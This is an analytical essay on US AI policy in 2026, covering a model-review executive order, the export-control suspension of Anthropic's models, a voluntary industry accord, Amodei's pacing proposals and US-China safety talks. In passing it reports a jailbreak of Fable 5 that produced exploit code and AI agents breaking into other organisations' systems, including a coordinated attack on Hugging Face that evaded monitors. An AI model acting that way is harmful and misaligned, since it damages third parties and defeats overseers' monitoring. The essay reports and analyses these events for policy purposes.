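Anthropic's warning about its own model had already changed federal policy by the time of the lawsuit. In April 2026 the company announced that the new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking. The Trump administration had promised to get out of the AI industry's way, but by the middle of June it had asked developers for early access to their best models and had forced two of Anthropic's models off the market.

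### Safety in the 2025 plan

President Biden's executive order of October 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, required companies training models with more than 10^26 FLOP to tell the government about their plans and safety tests. It also covered discrimination, privacy and workers' rights. Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed an order making American dominance in AI the goal of federal policy and calling for a plan to achieve it.

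The plan appeared in July 2025 as the White House's *Winning the Race* (2025). It opens with Trump calling for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" and has three parts, each with some safety items:

| Part | Main priorities | Safety items |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | Remove rules, encourage open models, use AI in government and the military | Research on understanding and controlling models, better testing methods |
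| Infrastructure | Speed up permits for data centers, chip factories and power plants | Cybersecurity for critical infrastructure, plans for responding to AI incidents |
| Diplomacy and security | Sell American AI to allies, tighten chip controls, counter Chinese influence | Tests of frontier models for national security risks, screening of synthetic DNA orders |

None of these items obliged a developer to have its models tested. Under the plan, NIST was also to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risks. Most of the remaining safety work concerns weapons, hacking or unreliable systems, which a government focused on winning would worry about anyway.

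### The order of June 2

Mythos made the hacking items urgent. In May, officials disagreed about whether to vet new models and how large a role to give the intelligence agencies (Uren, 2026, *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*). Trump was due to sign an order on May 21 but called it off, saying he didn't want to "get in the way of" America's lead in AI (binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). David Sacks and other technology leaders had reportedly phoned him first (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

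The draft order would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model, and some in the industry wanted 14 days. The order Trump signed on June 2 allows up to 30 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). By Raschka's estimate, a 90-day review could have lasted about as long as the American lead.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are "covered frontier models," based only on how good they are at hacking. The benchmarking process is classified, though officials may share their assessments with developers. A developer can ask whether an unfinished model is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" who will get it early to protect critical infrastructure. The 30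 days come before the release to those partners, so the public may wait longer.

The order's tests do not cover biological weapons or loss of control. NIST helps design the process, and its center CAISI already tests frontier models, but NIST is not among the bodies the NSA director must consult about which models to cover.

Participation is voluntary. The order's section on frontier models explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance, and the order gives nobody rights they could enforce in court. Just Security argued in a legal analysis that the administration couldn't lawfully have required licenses without an existing or new statute to authorize it. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought the order had the right structure but should have been mandatory.

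Trump's order invites companies to let intelligence officials test for one kind of danger, whereas Biden's required them to report their own tests for several. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) therefore overstates the similarity when it calls Trump's order a full circle in 17 months.

The order begins by praising the refusal to regulate AI and then sets up a government review, which the Internet Governance Project (2026) sees as a contradiction. The two are consistent if the review is mainly meant to give American defenders a head start. The order also creates a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, and tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better defensive tools. A month's warning helps with this work even if nobody intends to stop the release.

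### Nineteen days without Fable

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected defenders. Three days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a license before any foreign national could use either model, including Anthropic's own employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

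Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that researchers at Amazon had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it find several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic says that less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit. If so, the US government had suspended access to an American model over something a Chinese model could already do. Anthropic had good reason to play the finding down, but the government has not published evidence that contradicts Anthropic's account.

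On June 26 the Commerce Department let approved organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on protocols for future models. Commerce Secretary Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

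The security benefit is hard to see. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests more often. The defenders who had been using Mythos 5 lost access for two weeks, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes uncertainty among allied countries whose cyber capabilities had suffered.

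Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, according to Bove (2026). Safety researchers use the word differently, and a model could be aligned in Lutnick's sense and still deceive its American users.

The legal basis was new. The Commerce Department had often sent chip companies private letters telling them they needed a license to sell to a particular buyer, but according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. The AI Diffusion Rule had covered only trained parameters. The letter also treated remote use of a model as an export, although three advisory opinions still on the department's website said that remote access to software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to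 remote access, which suggests its sponsors thought the department lacked this power.

Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that no other agency had formally reviewed the decision and that none had to (S&P Global (2026)). A customer with employees in Canada has sued, arguing that the department exceeded its authority. Such lawsuits are difficult because the export control statute exempts most decisions made under it from the usual court review of agency decisions.

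### Whether this is licensing

On the day Mythos 5 became partly available again, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but, at the government's request, gave it only to a small group of partners. Sam Altman told users this was "bad news." Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad launch.

Two think tanks that usually disagree reached the same conclusion as Lee's *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026). *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, calls the June order an involuntary approval regime. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the administration's steps together created such a regime, though no single step did. A company that has seen a competitor lose its best product overnight will probably agree when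 officials ask it to wait.

The administration can answer that its order rules out licensing, though that became less convincing ten days after Trump signed it, and that OpenAI was free to refuse, which was never very convincing. But "licensing" doesn't quite describe the arrangement, because a license gives its holder some security. Anthropic says it worked with the government for weeks before the launch to test Fable 5's safeguards, and it still lost the model three days after releasing it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result "the worst version" of a licensing regime, because it is arbitrary and comes after the fact.

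Some critics suspect that the administration was punishing Anthropic. The two had been fighting since the company tried to limit how the military could use its models, and in February the Pentagon declared it a supply chain risk. The evidence for punishment is circumstantial. OpenAI also had to hold back a model, which suggests a wider policy, although it received a request rather than a ban like Anthropic's.

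People who want to beat China also objected. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that such limits could slow American companies and help Chinese rivals sell their models abroad. Some European lawmakers called Washington's ability to shut off access a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own AI. That reaction worked against the US government's goal of having the world depend on American models.

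### A rulebook few people have read

On August 4 the White House presented the finished framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to it. The administration does not plan to publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported some of its contents, citing people familiar with the process. The framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, though a person familiar with the briefing said it does not clearly define either term. During the review, the government holds the model in a secure environment and limits access to it, even for the developer's employees.

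Open-weight models appear to be exempt. The exemption covers companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek, which would be unlikely to volunteer for an NSA review, but also American developers of open-weight models. Open-weight models most need a check before release because nobody can recall them afterwards. Some of their developers are unhappy despite the exemption, since customers may prefer a closed model that the government seems to have approved.

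The framework starts too late to catch incidents like the July attack on Hugging Face. Companies were reportedly told to submit only models that are nearly ready for launch. The America First Policy Institute, which is close to Trump, wants disclosure of any sufficiently capable system at any stage of development.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the text of the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). On October 30 the government replied that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. The framework is a seven-page document dated July 31, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The government claims three exemptions for the framework, including one for classified information and one for internal deliberations, so it is protecting more than the secrets of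 its hacking tests.

### Four layers of promises

By late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems. On September 29 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from six companies: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The accord has one page of text and one page of signatures.

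Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of controls and audits:

| Layer | What companies should do | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking other systems | A level of risk at which they must stop |
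| Internal checks | Have a team confirm that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems | A fixed deadline |
| External audit | Have an independent auditor or evaluator assess the controls | Rules about who is qualified, and publication of the results |
| Board oversight | Have an independent committee of directors receive all the reports | A duty to tell the government or the public |

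The first layer improves on the June order because it covers training as well as release and more dangers than hacking. The third goes beyond what California's SB 53 requires. OpenAI and Meta had opposed SB 1047, which included compulsory audits, but a promise is much less of a burden to them than a law. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact* (2026) found no mention of repercussions for a company that breaks the accord, and notes that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators.

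Banks manage risk with a similar structure of internal controls and checks, outside auditors and a board committee. But banks also have government supervisors who can demand changes, and a federal board inspects the accountants who audit public companies. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. This is a good question, although Desai's company sells AI audits and would gain from strict standards for auditors.

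The board committee could also be weak in practice, because Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta and can replace directors who oppose him. Companies may also already have the safety information they need but fail to act on it. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

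The people involved described the accord differently. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding," compared it to a constitution and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing." Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord gives him most of what he wants because it relies on voluntary restraint. Amodei, who wants compulsory tests, signed it but told reporters it was only "a start." Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that it lets the companies decide the scope and scale of their own oversight.

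Sacks and Amodei can both endorse the same page because it postpones their disagreement. It acknowledges that turning the measures into laws may eventually make sense. Meanwhile, the administration was trying to override the state laws that already bind these companies.

### Super Intelligence by executive order

On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official correspondence, websites and reports. The order says the technology's improving capabilities represent "a new era of Super Intelligence." Trump had complained that the word "artificial" made the technology sound "fake." He also asked Congress to write the new term into law.

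This is framing in its simplest form. In Entman's terms, the new name shifts salience from the intelligence being an imitation to its power. The new name contains a judgment, that the technology is magnificent, but no problem, cause or remedy. People are less likely to ask whether a "super" system is good enough for a hospital or a tax office.

The name also makes it harder to discuss the risks of superintelligence. Bostrom and others use the word for something that does not exist yet and that many of them fear nobody could control. If federal documents use it for a chatbot that answers questions about passports, officials will need another term for what those researchers are warning about, and campaigners who want to ban superintelligence will have to explain that they don't mean the government's website.

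The new term could also backfire, because people who know it from warnings about human extinction may find it more alarming than the old one. There is no evidence yet that the order has changed anyone's opinion. NIST has put the new term into the name of its testing center, and Musk and Zuckerberg have started using it, but TechSpot thinks the public is extremely unlikely to adopt it.

### What national security gained and cost

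The national security argument got results quickly. The Commerce Department stopped two models three days after their release, whereas California took a year to pass a weaker safety bill after its governor vetoed the first. The department acted without Congress, and Anthropic complied even though it disagreed. The administration regards most AI regulation as an obstacle, but the national security argument allowed it to accept some checks. Without that argument, the federal government would probably have had none in 2026.

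It is less clear that the checks made anyone much safer. The intervention the public knows most about concerned a jailbreak that, according to Anthropic, gave attackers nothing new. The framework may have led companies to fix serious problems before release, but outsiders cannot know.

RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* warns that decisions about who may use these models are moving out of open politics. This creates a risk of favoritism. The Center for American Progress points out that officials could secretly name the Republican Party a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democrats. Nothing suggests that they have done so, but outsiders could not easily find out if they did.

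A company that thinks a decision is wrong also has few ways to challenge it. Regulators who refuse to approve a new drug have to explain why, and the manufacturer can ask for a hearing and then go to court. Anthropic received a letter without details and had to negotiate. It could offer the government joint research because it had staff and computing power that a start-up would lack.

Safety checks no longer cover most other harms. The June order's tests cover only hacking, and the accord adds biological and chemical risks and alignment. Neither deals with discrimination, lost jobs or children's safety, although these are closer to what people complained about during the midterms. A policy that defines the danger as a foreign enemy with an American model leaves out people in the United States who are treated unfairly because of an American company's model.

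Some secrecy is reasonable, because developers could train their models on the government's hacking benchmarks if they were published, and attackers could learn from them. But the government could still publish the rules. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but making the threshold for compute or capabilities public, so that developers know whether they face a review. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department could publish a general export control on models with certain abilities instead of writing to one company.

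Giving companies a right of appeal would probably require a new law. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to run the reviews. The Center for American Progress would let presidents restrict a model temporarily if they disclose the restriction and courts can review it. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe models under a transparent statute. It could probably meet such a law's requirements more easily than most of its competitors, but it has also experienced government intervention without one.

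## Slowing down while staying ahead, and talking to China

The law Anthropic wants is part of Amodei's plan to slow AI development without letting China take the lead. He set out the plan in two essays, in September and November 2026. It is the most direct attempt so far to address the concerns of both the safety and rivalry framings. Whether it can work depends largely on how much time the American lead gives the US to slow down.

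### The September debate

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026), he warned in posts that went viral that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Shultz's *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (2026) notes that Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* four days later.

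The essay gives two other reasons for slowing down. Amodei writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI now does more of the work of building its successors. The July attack on Hugging Face also alarmed him. He saw little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behavior, and he compares studying them then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models misbehave in ways worth studying, and that an extra year or two before they reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

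According to Parekh, Altman and Musk supported the proposal within hours, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. Parekh writes that Washington then "called it a hoax." Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). House Speaker Johnson argued against a moratorium, which Amodei had not asked for. Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and that outsiders confirm it.

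An executive gives up little by supporting a plan under which everybody slows down. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that on November 29, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the latest leap by its Gemini models. Self-improvement is the process Amodei most wants to slow.

### From three steps to five principles

The September essay proposes three steps, which companies and governments need not take in order:

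1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They check that it keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and the way the company trains them.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

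Anthropic committed to the first step alone and has begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei says some forms of the second would be legally difficult without government support. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, so a pact to delay new models could expose the companies to legal action.

The November essay turns the plan into an outline for a federal law covering only companies at or near the frontier. It has five principles:

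| Principle | What the law would do | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Make companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents | Companies assess themselves |
| Testing and auditing | Require tests by the government or licensed organizations, and let the government block training, internal use or release | Deciding which risks are unacceptable |
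| Embedded evaluators | Require companies to let outsiders check their safety practices from the inside | Keeping the evaluators independent |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | Make companies wait before they use a much more capable model to build better ones | Deciding which models count as much more capable |
| Pacing | Block models that reach set capability thresholds without matching progress on safety and security | Measuring progress on safety |

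The speed limit is the newest of these. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei describes recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end is the use of AI for mundane jobs such as writing code to filter training data, which companies have done for years. At the other end, which he calls full recursive self-improvement, a model would build its successor, and that successor would build another, without anyone intervening or understanding what was happening.

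Amodei wants companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. If a company finished a model much better at research than its last one, its researchers could use it during the wait to look for security flaws or study alignment, but they would have to develop the next generation with the old model. This would give people some time to examine each new model before it is used that way.

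*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) sorts proposals like these into input limits (less compute for research), safety gates (standards a model must meet before work continues) and speed limits (a cap on how much progress is made at a time). The waiting period is a speed limit and the fifth principle is a safety gate. Lifland would prefer an input limit, a cap on the compute that companies use for AI research. Leicht thinks input limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but that companies could game them fairly easily.

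Amodei also wants the law to let states go further in most areas and to leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees with both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, although he finds Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate.

### What Anthropic did by itself

On November 30 Amodei announced several voluntary measures. Whenever Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before its researchers can use that model to develop better ones. It has postponed pretraining (the main training run) of its next generation of models from November to January at the earliest, to better protect the trained parameters and improve alignment. It has also paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, and is moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and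 security work. Amodei says no incident caused the delay.

These measures probably slow AI down less than they seem to. Lifland, whose AI Futures Project builds forecasting models, estimates how long different rules would postpone two milestones:

| Waiting period for each new model | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
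| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

In Lifland's forecast, the six-week training delay has an effect of only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers keep working during the delay, so the postponed run can begin with better methods. The estimates are medians of very wide ranges, and Lifland favors a much longer slowdown. Still, the comparison suggests that which work a company pauses matters more than the length of the pause.

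Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is far more critical of the 14-day wait. He had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's first essay to slowing down to 50. He now thinks slowing to 85 is a closer comparison. If it took six more generations of models to reach a dangerous one, waiting 14 days for each would delay it by 12 weeks.

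### How much time a lead buys

Suppose the leader is *L* months ahead, wants to keep a margin of *M* months, and slows to a fraction *s* of its normal speed while its rival carries on as before. It can keep this up for

*t* = (*L* − *M*) / (1 − *s*)

months. With a margin of two months, this gives:

| Lead | Complete stop | Half speed | Three-quarters speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 10 months | 20 months | 40 months |
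| 6 months | 4 months | 8 months | 16 months |
| 3 months | 1 month | 2 months | 4 months |

A gentler slowdown lasts longer but doesn't add any delay. Eight months at half speed and four months at a standstill both delay progress by four months. However it spreads out the slowdown, the leader can therefore postpone dangerous capabilities by at most four months if it has a six-month lead, and by at most one month if it has a three-month lead.

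Copying can further reduce the time a leader can pause. If the rival can copy any released model within three months, a six-month lead becomes a three-month lead on the day the leader releases its best model, and the longest possible pause falls from four months to one. A leader that wants time for safety work should therefore keep its best model unreleased. But copying takes the rival only as far as the model it copies. If half of the rival's progress came from copying, it would catch up and then advance at half its former speed, so a leader that stayed paused would fall behind more slowly.

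Amodei's two essays are hard to reconcile on this point. In September he hoped for an extra year or two. In November, as Parekh reports, he wrote that the American lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months, and most published estimates are six months or less. Even a 12-month lead allows only ten months of delay if China doesn't slow down too.

The legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days would use up less of a country's lead. By Lifland's estimates, a country that started six months ahead would still lead by one to two and a half months when AI could do nearly all office work, while a country that started three months ahead would have fallen behind. These estimates assume that a month of progress is a fixed amount. If AI research speeds up first in the United States, its lead could grow during the slowdown, giving it more time to slow down without falling behind.

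According to Mowshowitz, Amodei responds to worries about China by arguing that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions, and has other ways to restrain China. He supports three bills on chips: the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. The last would require the location checks that Senator Cotton proposed in 2025. Each month that chip controls add to the lead gives companies another month for safety work, if they use it that way.

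Lifland thinks the slowdown must last many years, longer than any plausible American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. The difficulty is that a six-month lead leaves four months for negotiations, while the first American-Soviet agreement to limit strategic missiles took two and a half years.

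Leicht doubts that the question of China will settle the argument in Washington. He expects politicians to restrict AI if its progress frightens them enough, whether or not there is a deal with China. If nobody has prepared a careful method, he expects them to use a crude one, such as shutting down a laboratory or two. He therefore thinks accelerationists should consider pacing too.

### Is a Chinese lead the greater danger?

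All these figures include the two-month margin, which assumes that letting China draw level would be very bad. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but calls Amodei's case for the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated." He asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh those, he sees no reason to assume the United States could still control it.

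The best reply is more modest than Amodei's claim. Mythos Preview's results suggest that a government with the best hacking model could find flaws in other countries' software first. The Chinese government already uses AI for repression, and Anthropic argues that the countries that lead in AI can shape the rules for its use. These are good reasons to prefer an American lead, but they don't show that losing it for a few months would be worse than losing control of AI.

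This affects how long a slowdown can last. Someone who could tolerate drawing level with China can use all six months of the lead to slow down, rather than four. Someone who thinks even near-parity would be a catastrophe can use almost none of it. Amodei treats uncertain evidence about dangerous AI as a reason for caution, and does the same with uncertain evidence about a Chinese lead. Both positions are reasonable, but the first favors slowing down and the second favors protecting the lead, and neither essay explains how to weigh one risk against the other.

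### An interested party sets the pace

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting him decide what to do about it. When Amodei proposed slowing the race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. In his newsletter post *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale.

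Karpf's more practical objection is that evaluators who are inside Anthropic only because the company agreed to it lack the power of the bank supervisors Amodei compares them to. Those supervisors have influence because the government can punish a bank that ignores them.

A slowdown might help the leading companies. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, thinks the call for pacing may be sincere but would also be strategically useful, because it would give them time to reduce the "overhangs" that advancing models create. Investors did not seem troubled by Anthropic's decision to delay its next model, and its shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. One day's trading doesn't show why investors bought the shares, but it does undermine the idea that a company can't wait six weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*,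 notes that the company was also facing growing criticism from the AI safety community, once its closest ally.

The November proposal answers part of Karpf's criticism. It would give the government the power to block models through a defined process, and would bind Anthropic along with everyone else. Evaluators would also report to a government that could act on their findings. Until Congress passes such a law, companies set the pace themselves, under voluntary promises such as the White House accord.

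### A lead as the price of an agreement

The demand to stay ahead may also make an agreement with China harder to reach. Shultz accuses Amodei of agitating for an AI cold war while denying it, and quotes him describing his own "hawkish position on China." Amodei writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, which is not literally a demand for a permanent lead. But he sets no date after which the United States could stop insisting on its lead, so Beijing has little reason to treat the two demands differently.

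A joint slowdown that preserved today's gap would require China to accept second place. More chips would be an obvious offer in return, but Amodei doesn't want to loosen export controls, so China's main benefit would be avoiding a disaster. As in the stag hunt, that could be enough if China's leaders fear losing control of AI as much as he does. Otherwise, they would have little reason to sign.

His defenders can point out that countries often negotiate while they compete, and that smaller agreements don't require anyone to settle who is ahead. The events of late September support both points.

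### The Trump–Xi summit

Trump received Xi Jinping at the White House on September 24, and the state visit ended the next day. Early reports made it seem that the visit had achieved nothing on AI. *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026), published on the evening of the 24th, Washington time, began with a two-month extension of the trade truce. The next day, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026) reported that the leaders had agreed on a relationship based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity."

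The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) came out at about 11:30 p.m. on September 25, too late for either report. Beijing did not comment at first, but confirmed the agreement on the 26th. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which differ slightly:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
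| Subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Other agreement | A communication channel for "SI incidents" | A communication channel for "AI incidents" |

According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence." The Chinese statement calls it AI.

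The early reports were incomplete, but their low expectations proved correct. Wu (2026) wrote *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* after both governments had published their statements and still found "no major breakthroughs," although some experts considered the steps important. The governments had agreed to talk and to warn each other, but not to limit anything. They also planned a memorandum on preventing military crises, and Xi said that AI must develop under human control.

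Treasury Secretary Bessent later said that each government should be able to warn the other quickly when one of its own country's models is involved in a serious incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on November 17 that public statements included no details on who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert. Two days later, the new American limits on renting chips to Chinese companies took effect, in the same month that Washington expected to discuss safety with China.

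Amodei welcomed the channel, which resembles the contact line that Xiao of Tsinghua University had suggested. But a government can only pass on what it knows, and OpenAI was slow to notice what its own agents had done to Hugging Face. For the channel to give useful warnings, companies in each country would first need to monitor their agents and report problems quickly to their own governments.

The two governments would also have to decide what to report. They could start with incidents in which an AI agent enters the other country's systems without permission, or in which a developer can't shut its agent down. A vague duty to report "serious" incidents would let each side stay silent about anything embarrassing.

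### What rivals can study together

Some safety research would help a rival build better AI. A method that makes a model more reliable at following instructions prevents accidents, but also makes the model more useful to an army. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall et al., 2025) therefore compares four areas of research instead of judging cooperation as a whole. The criteria are whether joint work would advance dangerous capabilities, help the rival in particular, expose secrets or give the rival an opportunity to do harm.

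They find that two areas may be suitable: ways of verifying what others are doing with AI, and shared protocols. A protocol might set out how a laboratory should isolate an agent that has escaped from a test, and both countries could publish it without revealing how they train models. Tests for dangerous capabilities are riskier to share. To check whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, a tester needs to know what useful help would look like, and that knowledge is itself dangerous. The two countries could still agree on which dangers to test for and exchange only the conclusions.

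The same distinction applies to the July attack. American researchers could tell their Chinese counterparts how hundreds of agents coordinated unnoticed, and which signs the monitors missed, without revealing the software flaws that the agents exploited.

### What verification would need

A promise to slow down is harder to check than a shared protocol. Inspectors would need to find out where each country's advanced chips are and what they are used for, without seeing the models.

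The researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to do this in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a coded fingerprint of the parameters it was working on. The developer would later give a record of its training runs to inspectors, who would repeat small parts of those runs to check whether the fingerprints matched. They could do this in a data center that both sides trusted, so the parameters would never leave it.

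Inspectors wouldn't have to examine every chip. If a secret training run used 1% of a country's declared chips, a random check of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

This works only for chips that inspectors know about, so they would also need chipmakers' sales records and a way to find hidden data centers.

The limit on self-improvement would be the hardest of the limits in Amodei's plan to verify abroad. A company that breaks the waiting period uses the same model on the same chips as one that obeys it, and differs only in the questions its researchers ask. Embedded evaluators could read the internal records, but Washington is unlikely to admit Chinese evaluators to Anthropic, or Beijing to admit American ones to DeepSeek. A cap on the chips used in any one training run would be a cruder limit, but inspectors could check it without reading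 anyone's research.

Export controls complicate even that, because a Chinese company with smuggled Nvidia chips would not declare them if doing so could bring American sanctions. Those are the chips inspectors would most need to find. An agreement would probably have to let China declare them without penalty, which would mean forgiving some of the smuggling that the controls are supposed to stop.
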